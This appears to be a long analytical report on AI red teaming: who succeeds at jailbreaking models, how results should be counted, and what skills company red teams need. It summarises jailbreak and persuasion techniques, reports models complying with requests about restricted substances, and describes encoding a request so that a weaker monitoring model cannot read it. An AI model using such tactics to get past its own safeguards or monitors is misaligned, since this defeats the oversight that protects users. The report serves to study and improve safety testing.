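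One security engineer began by submitting single prompts that got past the safeguards, and he was frustrated when the panel rejected them. The panel then introduced $50 bounties for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. It received so many single-prompt jailbreaks that it stopped paying for them at the end of the first day, which frustrated him again. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to build a systematic case and left with $2,350, including a bonus for the best body of work. He is only one person and had a lot of coaching, but he adapted to a new standard of proof in two days.

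One policy researcher instead read the model card closely. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses, which could be taken to include legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, and that some of it was wrong or invented. The panel accepted the point and amended the card to make legal advice an unsupported use, though OLMo could still give it. McGregor and colleagues expect the warning to protect responsible users. It won't do much for people who never read model cards, and lawyers had already filed court papers citing cases that chatbots had made up.

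Even with the card, the panel had to make its own judgements. Whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, and some material that is taboo or illegal in one country is acceptable in another. The panel also discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system told OLMo to refuse but didn't guarantee a refusal. The contestants couldn't see this, so some were unknowingly reporting a fault in the set-up.

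### Deciding what counts before the test

The DEF CON panel changed its criteria halfway through, which is understandable in a first attempt but makes results hard to compare. Feffer and colleagues had already proposed that teams decide beforehand which vulnerability they are looking for, how much risk is acceptable and how they will measure success. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) give similar advice in more detail in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*. They want every team to write down what it will test and how it will score the results before it starts. All three work for Scale, which does red-teaming for AI developers and other clients.

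This matters more for cyber misuse than for most subjects because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A scan for open ports helps a security team close them and helps a criminal get in. Scale's graders therefore give each conversation two scores. They score the user's request before reading the reply, since a dangerous reply makes an innocent question look sinister. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user had named a target.

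The graders score a conversation as a whole, because an attacker can split a job into pieces that each look harmless. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

In September 2026 Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies, counting one as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

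The choice of definition can't explain a gap as large as the one between 44% and 1%, but smaller differences deserve more caution. One per cent of 1,849 is about 18 replies, and a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 would produce about nine false violations. Contrary to Scale's own advice, each prompt was a single message, so the test couldn't measure how the models respond when an attacker splits a job into pieces.

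### How many attempts are enough?

Once a team has decided what counts as a failure, it can estimate how often failures happen. If each attempt independently has probability p of producing a failure, the chance that n attempts produce none is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 300, the chance of at least one failure is about 95%.

The same formula shows how high p could be even when no attempt fails. If 100 independent attempts produce no failures, setting the chance of that result, (1 − p)^100, equal to 5% gives a p of just under 3%. So at 95% confidence, the model may still fail about three times in 100. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit.

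| Independent attempts | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1% | Highest failure rate still plausible after no failures (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 14% |
| 50 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 0.3% |

A penetration tester who is used to confirming a fix by trying the old exploit a few times will need to change that habit when testing models. If an attack works 5% of the time and the developer's fix does nothing, there is still a more than one-in-three chance that 20 further attempts will all fail and the fix will appear to work.

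Large totals can also hide small samples. If Scale had spread its prompts evenly over the eight capabilities and 20 tactics, each combination would have had about 12. A model that passed all 12 could still have a failure rate above 20% there. A failure rate too low for any red team to notice can also matter once a product is popular. If one request in 100,000 fails, a tester who makes 300 attempts has a 0.3% chance of seeing a failure, while a service that handles a million requests a day will have about ten.

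This assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Imagine two models that each fail on 1% of requests, one at random whatever the wording, and the other every time on one wording in 100 and never on the rest. A tester who sends one wording 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing the first model fail but only a 1% chance of seeing the second fail. With 300 different wordings chosen at random, the chance is 95% for both. So it helps to vary the prompt as well as repeat it, and to record which attempts were repeats and which were variations.

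Repeating a prompt adds nothing if the model's settings make it always return the same answer. Within one conversation, earlier attempts affect later ones because the model's previous replies are part of its input. Testers who borrow each other's prompts are partly repeating the same experiment. If the developer changes a filter during testing, the attempts before and after the change belong to different tests.

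Attackers learn from each refusal, so their hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. If a model has an average failure rate of 1% because it always fails on one wording in a hundred, an attacker who finds that wording can reuse it and succeed every time.

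## Why have people without security training succeeded, and do they still?

To steal an invoice from the faulty website, a person has to know that a browser sends requests and that users can edit them. A person can attack a chatbot without such knowledge, by typing a request and, if the chatbot refuses, typing a different one. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people with no background in security or machine learning used this method to get chatbots to do many things their developers had tried to prevent.

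The success of people without security training is probably the best reason to doubt that security expertise matters much in AI red teaming, but it has several possible explanations. Attacking a chatbot may depend on some other skill, such as persuasion. Early safeguards may have been so weak that getting past them took hardly any skill. Or so many people may have tried that some were bound to succeed. If weak safeguards were the main reason, untrained people should fail more often now that some developers have strengthened them. If the main reason was skill at persuasion, they might still succeed.

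### Ninety-two people and one forbidden request

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5, then a widely available model, to write a believable fake news story. The researchers recruited participants through social media and word of mouth. All had used ChatGPT, and almost two-thirds were aged 18 to 25. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked, but each had to be a new conversation, so nobody could overcome the model's refusals gradually over a long exchange.

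Beforehand, each participant rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking language models from 1 to 10. The researchers called the 46 who chose 5 or lower novices and the other 46 experts. The "experts" therefore felt they knew a fair amount about jailbreaking but did not necessarily have security training. Few participants rated themselves 8 or higher.

Thirty-nine of the novices and 11 of the experts began by simply asking for the fake story, which failed every time. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those attempts failed too. Most experts imitated jailbreaks already in circulation, often reusing the same keywords.

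The experts were more likely to get a detailed story and to find several ways of getting one, while some novices failed at every attempt. Even so, many novices succeeded, and their ideas were more varied than the experts', possibly because they had fewer existing jailbreaks in mind. Some novices presented the fake story as a way to protect somebody, an approach that wasn't among the 448 jailbreaks the researchers had collected from websites and forums. Everyone who tried this got a detailed story at least once.

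Half of the novices and half of the experts could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Access made no statistically significant difference to people's best results (p = 0.12), but with only 46 people in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The experts' advantage seems to have come from knowing this target. They knew not to waste time asking plainly, and they remembered what had worked for other people, much as Votipka's reverse engineers recognised arrangements they had seen in other routers. But anyone could have picked up this knowledge on Reddit in an evening. A penetration tester with 20 years' experience who had never read those forums might well have counted as a novice, so we can't tell from the experiment whether security experience would have helped. It does suggest that knowing what has worked before has a drawback, because people tend to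 stick to it.

A request for a fake news story was also fairly easy to disguise. Novelists, satirists and teachers have good reasons to want one, and a model that refused them all would be annoying to use. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for wanting detailed help with a biological weapon, so success with fake news stories in the GPT-3.5 era is weak evidence about the requests that developers now guard most closely.

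### Why ordinary language was enough

The 28 attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed included an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester, an assistant professor, a software engineer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Eight had doctorates, and two had no qualification beyond high school. Many worked in technology or research, but few had job titles related to security.

People without security training could write their attacks in ordinary language and, as Inie and colleagues point out, they could also read the results. Anybody can tell when a chatbot has suggested cannibalism, whereas someone who tampers with a phone's operating system may need training to tell whether it worked. One interviewee challenged friends and family, as a game, to get forbidden answers out of a model.

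But some answers take specialist knowledge to judge. Someone without chemistry training can see that a model has produced a recipe for a poison, but not whether the recipe would work. The early attackers mostly wanted things that a layperson could recognise, so their lack of specialist knowledge hindered them less than it would in a test of a model's weapons expertise.

Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had stopped trying to explain why an attack worked, which the paper calls an "alchemist mindset". Interviewees compared prompts to spells and models to demons, and one likened the activity to hacking at something with a machete. Another objected to the word "toolbox" because people usually know what a tool will do. This attitude suited work on models, though it might frustrate an auditor. Nobody could trace a model's behaviour to a line of code, so people who didn't expect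 an explanation weren't held up by the lack of one.

They were also persistent, mostly because they were enjoying themselves. One described getting stuck in a trance of trial and error for an hour or two. They posted their results on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, where other people copied and altered them. Newcomers could start from the best of these attempts, so it is a little misleading to think of an untrained attacker as working alone.

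Professionals relied on the same posts. An interviewee from a corporate red team said the team first attacked AI systems with a methodical framework from academic research. When it moved on to models that output text instead of a number, it started over, did what Twitter users had been doing for the previous six months, and began building new tools. This is one person's account, but a professional had little reason to exaggerate how much the team relied on hobbyists.

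None of this shows how often untrained people succeeded. The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. They would have missed anyone who tried briefly to trick a chatbot, failed and gave up.

### Does persuasion work on a model?

Con artists trick people using ordinary language, and some penetration testers do the same with permission. For instance, they might phone an employee, pretend to be from the IT department and ask for a password. If the same tricks work on language models, that would help explain how people without technical skills succeeded. It would also mean that some security professionals already had a relevant skill that doesn't depend on reading code.

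In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. They asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted substance. Each persuasive prompt had a matching control prompt without the persuasion. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33% of the control prompts and 72% of the persuasive ones.

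Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, on three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. This time every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and type of prompt, or 126,000 in all. Persuasion raised the rate of partial or full compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

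| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A family tie with the person asking | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | A claim that other people commonly do this | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | A sign that time was running out | 54% | 63% |
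| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A sign that the user had made more effort for the model | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. This is good evidence that persuasive cues affect language models from different companies. The absolute percentages are less informative, because the researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. They also tested smaller, cheaper models, which may have weaker safeguards than their developers' best models.

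Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although all of them asked for the same six substances and none contained the persuasive cue. The plain request used as the control for commitment worked 47% of the time. Four of the seven persuasive versions did worse than that, apparently because the text around the request made a refusal more likely and the persuasion didn't fully make up for it. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, since the results depended heavily on how they worded each one.

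This makes it harder to predict from human psychology what will work. One of Yu's participants suggested moving gradually from a harmless request to the forbidden one, which resembles the commitment principle. Yu and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, and it failed halfway. In the 2026 experiment, however, starting with an easier request was the most effective technique. The two tests used different models, requests and wording, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

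Meincke and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is sociological, not technical, and that exploiting it takes no special expertise. The experiment partly supports this, since none of the prompts required technical skill. But the researchers wrote the prompts with help from one of the world's best-known experts on persuasion, and they never compared good persuaders with bad ones. A barrister or a salesperson reads the other person's reactions and builds trust over time. This plausibly helps with a model too, but nobody in the experiment had to do it.

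The effect of persuasion also shrank, from about 39 percentage points in the first study to 16 in the second. The researchers attribute this partly to the models' ability to reason and partly to the harder request. The models' written reasoning sometimes identified the flattery. Persuasion may therefore become less useful as developers train models to recognise it, though people can try subtler forms.

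### The lawyer from Melbourne

Untrained people have had their most visible successes in public contests. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, launched a website called the Arena in September 2024, where people compete for prizes by getting models to break their rules. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), which is based on an interview with Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson.

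The targets were fairly weak. Fredrikson recalls that contestants in the first competition could jailbreak models from every company. Open models from Chinese developers often took only minutes to break. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day.

The Arena's Discord channel grew to about 15,000 members. In a community that size, untrained people can win most of the prizes even if training helps a lot. Suppose 15,000 people enter a contest and 1,500 of them are security professionals. If each professional has three chances in 1,000 of beating the hardest model and everyone else has one in 1,000, there would be about 18 winners, and 13 or 14 of them would have no security training.

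We can't tell from the winners' occupations whether training helps. We would also need to know how many people of each background entered and how many of them failed. The type of event also affects who enters. The thousands of people who signed up to attack chatbots at DEF CON in 2023 had already chosen to attend a hacker conference, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The lawyer's success shows that a person can reach the very top without a career in security, but not that most lawyers would make any progress.

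Contests also tend to have an unusually clear test of success. Inie and colleagues describe an earlier worldwide competition, HackAPrompt, in which the goal was almost always to get a model to output one particular sentence, so contestants didn't have to decide what counted as a flaw. The researchers wonder whether such a narrow goal influenced the strategies people used.

By October 2026, when Gray Swan relaunched the Arena, the work had become more technical. Many of the targets are now agents, models that browse the web and take actions for a user, and an attacker may have to plant instructions in something the agent will read. Fredrikson told Kahn that setting up these tests and attacks takes significantly more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did. He thinks fewer people are able and willing to red-team the leading models as a result. The community hasn't shrunk, but he says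 it would have without a lot of work by his company.

"Capable and willing" combines skill and motivation. Some people may lack the technical skill for the new attacks, while others could learn but don't want to spend their weekends on them. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could still become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new Arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to help. His company needs new testers, so he has a reason to sound encouraging. He has much less reason to say that the pool of capable people has shrunk, so that remark is more credible than his optimism about beginners.

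### From ten minutes to seven hours

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested safeguards for several years. In an early test, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it used basic jailbreaks on four models and got harmful responses in 90% to 100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. The researchers performed each attack five times. If they counted a case as a success when at least one attempt worked, and if the attempts were independent, an attack that worked 37% of the time would have reached 90%, and anyone could have achieved that by repeating it.

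AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Both were tested on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert red teamer found a universal jailbreak for the earlier system in ten minutes, because a publicly known one worked. Breaking the later system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

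The need to invent an attack matters more than the seven hours it took, because plenty of hobbyists would spend a weekend on a puzzle like this. Someone with no training could have found the public jailbreak for the earlier system and pasted it in, but for the later one there was nothing to copy. However, AISI's comment about novices is a prediction, and its experts were experienced in attacking models, so the comparison doesn't show whether an ordinary penetration tester would have done any better than a determined hobbyist.

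Developers made attacks harder by adding layers of protection. AISI mentions safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). In some cases a more capable model may even be easier to attack, because it can converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. To come up with this attack, an attacker has to think of the product as several parts with different abilities, which is closer to penetration testing than to ordinary persuasion.

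Protection also varies greatly by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, which summarises a talk by AISI's red team leader (Davies, 2025), reports that getting past a model's protections takes five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. It also describes open-weight models, which anybody can download, as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI points out that users of open-weight models can cheaply remove the training that makes them refuse and switch off any separate monitoring. Once a skilled person has done this and shared the altered model, others can misuse it without any skill.

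More recent results are equally mixed. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98% to 100% of the time. The subjects included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged.

Two months later FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while FAR.AI's attacks failed to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Other attackers might still succeed against those two. As of its December 2025 report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it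 had tested.

AISI's red team has continued to get past models' safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven hours, because a few hacking tips may be a much smaller achievement than a universal jailbreak. Against another system, which the article doesn't name for safety reasons, the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of questions until the system produced a recipe for a lethal mixture. This method is still trial and error, but it requires someone who can program.

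Untrained people can still succeed against poorly defended models, often by copying. They probably succeed much less often against the best-defended ones, at least on the most dangerous subjects. Weak safeguards therefore explain a good deal of their early success. A talent for language is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't account for the rise in attack time from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

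### One failure or a whole class of them

People often use the word "jailbreak" for very different achievements. In his talk, Davies distinguishes a one-off case in which a model says something toxic from a universal jailbreak. He describes the latter as a recipe that consistently produces accurate, harmful information and that a user can rely on throughout a process requiring many exchanges with the model.

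For example, suppose a harmful project needs answers to 20 forbidden questions, and a jailbreak works on 30% of attempts. An attacker who tries each question up to five times has an 83% chance of getting any given answer, but only about a 2.5% chance of getting all 20. With a jailbreak that works 95% of the time, up to two tries per question give a 95% chance of getting all 20. These figures assume that attempts are independent and ignore the risk that repeated failures will get the attacker banned, which would hurt the user of the less reliable jailbreak more.

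Most of the famous successes by untrained people were single examples of a model failing. Yu's participants needed only one fake news story, and Inie's interviewees often wanted something funny to post. One such example is valuable to a developer who believed the safeguard was sound, but less useful to one who already knows the model sometimes fails. That is why the judges at DEF CON in 2024 sent back so many single examples.

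A developer also wants to find as many different weaknesses as possible, which gives a varied crowd an advantage. Suppose a model has ten equally findable weaknesses and each tester finds one at random. On average, ten testers will find six or seven different weaknesses, and finding all ten will take about 29 testers. But if all the testers copy the same well-known jailbreak, they will find only one weakness, however many testers there are. The variety that Yu and colleagues saw among novices could therefore be worth more to a developer than the experts' higher scores.

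The crowd can't easily organise its own findings, though. Somebody has to notice that 40 reports describe the same weakness, or that nobody has tested requests in Welsh. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no structured way of recording their prompts and results, and many thought they should have one. Contests can make this worse because they pay for successes. A contestant has no reason to report the 200 prompts that failed, but a developer needs those failures to work out how often an attack succeeds.

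To cover a whole class of failures, testers also have to try plain requests that a skilled attacker would consider a waste of time. Three-quarters of Yu's experts didn't start with the plain request, and they were right, because it never worked. But AISI has found that protection can be uneven even within a single category of misuse, so that a model answers some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A tester who always starts with a jailbreak won't discover that these requests work without one.

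## What have company red teams said about the skills they need?

Several companies that test models have written about whom they chose to employ. Microsoft's account is the most useful for judging the value of security expertise, because its AI red team grew out of security work. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team started in 2018 and had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. In its early years it looked for conventional security holes and for ways to fool older machine-learning systems, such as programs that recognise objects in photographs.

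### Starting again with GPT-4

In 2022, Microsoft's AI Red Team got early access to GPT-4, OpenAI's unreleased language model. Siva Kumar (2025), who founded the team, recalls in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that its tools, list of known failure types and processes suddenly didn't work. He gave a similar account in CSO's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), adding that the team had to rethink what it means to red-team an AI system.

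The team had spent about four years attacking AI, so it was better prepared than almost anyone in security, but it still had to start again. The corporate red team that Inie and colleagues heard about also had to start again when it moved to language models. A company has little reason to invent failures of its own tools, so this is fairly good evidence that knowledge of particular attacks can go out of date very quickly.

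The team's approach to planning seems to have lasted better. According to *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI Models* (2023), Siva Kumar prepared for a test by gathering information from Microsoft's threat intelligence staff about current threats. He then worked with the company's other red teams to choose which vulnerabilities to target and how. A conventional red team could prepare for a network test in much the same way.

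Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every operation in terms of the system, the actor the testers are imitating, the techniques, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. Where they can, they match the techniques to MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, two public catalogues of attacks on computer networks and on AI systems. In one operation, the team connected a language model to speech software to see whether a criminal could automate scam calls. The table describes that operation and the image generator test, in which the team asked for pictures of secretaries and bosses.

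| Heading | Scam calls | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| System | A language model connected to speech software | A model that draws pictures from a description |
| Actor | A scammer | An ordinary user |
| Technique | A jailbreak | Plain requests that don't mention gender |
| Weakness | Too little safety training | Bias in the model |
| Impact | People fall for a convincing caller | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes |

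A penetration tester would find the scam operation familiar. The biggest change to the job is that some cases, like the image generator, involve no attacker. Siva Kumar told CSO that in 2019 he would have described his work as imitating hostile states and other advanced attackers. His team still does that, but it also imitates what it calls "a teenager with a potty mouth" and people who mean no harm.

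### Begin with the harm and try the easy attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues plan backwards from the possible harm because they think this makes the findings more likely to matter. The same model can help with creative writing and summarise patients' medical records, and a mistake that is trivial in a short story could be dangerous in a medical summary. Testers therefore need to know what the product is for. They can usually learn this from the product team or by using the product, without knowing how the model was trained.

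It also helps to know what the model can do. An attack that writes a request in a simple code may work on a large model, but it fails on a small one that can't read the code. This is a little like a penetration tester finding out which software a server runs before choosing an exploit, except that the red teamer has to learn the model's abilities mostly by trial and error.

Another lesson is that testers can break most AI systems without advanced mathematics. In a gradient-based attack, a program uses the model's weights to calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, then builds an input that produces the output the attacker wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as this and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. They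 also target only the model, while the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts of a system.

The paper draws on research by Apruzzese and colleagues into phishing websites that got past an automated detector. The criminals used crude tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. They knew how people recognise a brand and apparently didn't need to know much about machine learning.

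Using the simplest attack that works should come naturally to penetration testers, who already look for the easiest way into a system. It may be harder for people trained in machine learning research, where a crude attack that works is less impressive than an elegant one.

Siva Kumar's support for the lesson is weaker than it first appears. His team searched the forums where people share jailbreaks and found none of the strings of text that gradient-based programs generate, while well-known jailbreaks in ordinary language were widespread. The search shows what hobbyists share, but a government with a working gradient-based attack would be unlikely to post it there. The paper also describes products from 2024 and earlier, and AISI's red team has since used a custom algorithm against a better-defended system. Trying the easy attack first is still sensible, but a tester who can only do easy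 attacks will probably get stuck sooner than they would have in 2024.

### A neuroscientist on the red team

Microsoft gradually hired people for its red team who would once have seemed out of place in security. In an article on its work with generative AI, Microsoft mentions a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. By April 2025 the team also had experts in social psychology and bioweapons, according to SC Media, and its members spoke 17 languages fluently between them. They included Ivy League graduates, people who hadn't finished college, military veterans and people who had been in prison.

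Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons for wanting such a mixture. The simplest is that somebody has to judge the models' answers. They consider language models good enough at recognising hate speech or sexual content, but less reliable at assessing answers about medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers without the right training also struggle to judge answers on these subjects.

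Their second reason is that harm depends on culture as well as language. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft had safety-trained them only in English, but their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. This slightly weakens the case for hiring people just to repeat English tests in other widely spoken languages. The result is weak evidence about languages with less training data, and even a perfect translator may not notice that a harmless-looking joke insults a minority in a particular country.

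The third reason is emotional intelligence, meaning the ability to tell how an answer would feel to the person receiving it. Team members use it when they play chatbot users in distress. Siva Kumar admits that the industry handles conventional security failures better than psychological harm because it has dealt with them for longer. A security engineer may well have this skill, but security training doesn't make that likely.

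Microsoft's published accounts mention security engineers alongside these specialists but don't give the number of each, so the team could be almost all security engineers or only half. The list of specialists shows which gaps Microsoft wanted to fill, but not how much of the daily work still depends on security training.

### How OpenAI chooses outside testers

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe how the company recruits testers from outside. They give four purposes for doing so, with examples for the first three:

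- to discover new risks, as when testers found that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's own voice without anyone asking it to;
- to test safeguards, as when testers of the image generator DALL-E got sexually explicit pictures by describing things that merely look similar;
- to add specialist knowledge, as when scientists examined how well the o1 models could plan biology experiments and handle questions about laboratory safety;
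- to get an independent opinion from people who don't work for OpenAI.

Only the second clearly requires an attacker's skills, and that example took more visual imagination than knowledge of computers. Anyone listening could have noticed the copied voice, though a fraud expert might have understood sooner how a criminal could use it. Independence isn't a skill, and even an expert hacker employed by OpenAI couldn't provide it.

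OpenAI first asks what it needs to know about a model, then looks for people who can find out. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were misleading pictures and bias. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) also mentions knowledge of regional politics and the languages a tester speaks. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest varying the age, gender, education and location of testers within a group.

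OpenAI still uses a security practice, threat modelling, to decide which areas deserve attention before it recruits anyone. Its staff choose the first areas because they have seen the early test results and know what the developers expect the model to do. The outside experts then narrow or widen the list. A toxicologist could therefore spend weeks testing a model without doing any threat modelling, which is the part of the job most like security work.

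Testers also have to write up their findings in a form OpenAI can use. They usually record the prompts and answers, the type of problem, how risky they think it is, and how they reached that rating. Penetration testers routinely write similar reports, but a doctor or political scientist may need a template. OpenAI provides instructions and sometimes a website for comparing answers side by side, so outsiders can take part without knowing how to program.

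Ahmad and colleagues expect that testers will need to know more to judge how risky an answer is as models get better at difficult subjects, and that stronger safeguards will take more effort to break. The sharp rise in the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak fits the second prediction. If both predictions are right, the person best able to judge an answer about virology will less often be the person best able to extract it, and developers will have to get the two to work together.

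The paper covers only external testers, so it doesn't show that OpenAI relies on chemists and linguists instead of hackers. OpenAI also employs internal red teams, which may already include plenty of people who know how to attack software.

### Security experts as judges

Cybersecurity appears in OpenAI's list of subjects next to medicine, law and elections. The cybersecurity questions cover what the model could do for hackers and defenders, such as whether it can find vulnerabilities or write a phishing message aimed at a particular person. A security expert who answers them does the same job as a biologist who checks a laboratory protocol. They don't need to trick the model, because someone else can do that or OpenAI can give them a version without safeguards.

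Oathout and colleagues want cyber experts for the same purpose. They advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, because attackers use it that way, and then having experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. Someone who has analysed malware for ten years could make that judgement on their first day. This is probably the most direct use of security expertise in AI red-teaming. It depends on being able to read code, though that skill is of little use for understanding the model itself.

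A malware analyst's expertise helps in judging a model's output only when the feared harm is a cyberattack. The analyst is no better than a layperson at judging whether a chatbot's advice about a drug overdose is safe.

In 2023, NVIDIA was giving security engineers and companies crash courses in how to red-team algorithms, according to *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI Models*. A crash course makes sense only if NVIDIA thought the engineers already had most of the skills they needed. Google seems to have seen the job similarly that year, since it introduced its AI red team as "ethical hackers" in the title of an article that Ahmad and colleagues cite. These descriptions aren't evidence of how well the hackers did.

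One of Anthropic's early efforts relied on broader human judgement. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's 2022 dataset with three other widely used collections of test material. The dataset has about 38,000 examples written by people, and it counts an answer as harmful if people judged it harmful. This method suits weapons much less than it suits insults and offensive jokes, where ordinary people's reactions are a large part of what matters.

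### Help from universities

Microsoft has since concluded that no single internal team, however varied, can supply all the expertise red teaming needs. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) argues that many of the most serious failures take deep subject knowledge, several languages or an understanding of a region to find. It announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance in July 2026. The company has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its red-team operations.

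The announcement compares the scheme to computer security, where independent researchers routinely find problems that a vendor would have missed. So Microsoft is borrowing a practice from security while looking outside the field for people to do the work.

The gifts come without conditions, so the labs don't have to test any Microsoft product. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000 for its existing work on the long-term effects of highly capable AI. If every lab got the same, the total would be $450,000, which is tiny for Microsoft. The network of specialists is more likely than the gifts to change who does the testing, but Microsoft hasn't announced how many people have joined or what they have found.

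### What testers told interviewers

Testers who speak anonymously to researchers can be franker than companies, which choose what to publish about their red teams. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work for technology companies, universities, government projects and outside testing firms. Their average age was 26 and more than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming, so few can have had long careers in security.

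Members of company red teams described very different jobs. A tester at an outsourcing firm saw his job as imitating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems. A risk management expert compared the work to content moderation. He and his colleagues received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. That work requires patience and some knowledge of what the authorities object to, but hardly any of a code auditor's skills.

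One interviewee's story suggests that other experts also have trouble transferring their skills. He was an engineer on a therapy chatbot whose developers had brought in psychologists. The psychologists had sound questionnaires but didn't know how people behave with a chatbot. Users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them the questionnaires. They were also impatient with long ones, so the team shortened them.

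Knowing the developers well could also be a disadvantage. A university researcher said that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults in the training and became less creative. The risk expert's manager told his team not to bother with attacks already on the internet, because the engineers would have fixed those. This was bad advice if the target was similar to DeepSeek's model, on which an old public jailbreak still worked.

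Many of the difficulties came from schedules and managers rather than from finding flaws. Testing usually came after the developers had finished the software, so a serious finding meant delay and expense. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team got into the back end of an AI weather forecasting system and paused its sensors. Its managers had earlier thought the fake disaster reports it generated might be good publicity, but they became furious as the attacks continued and ordered the team to stop.

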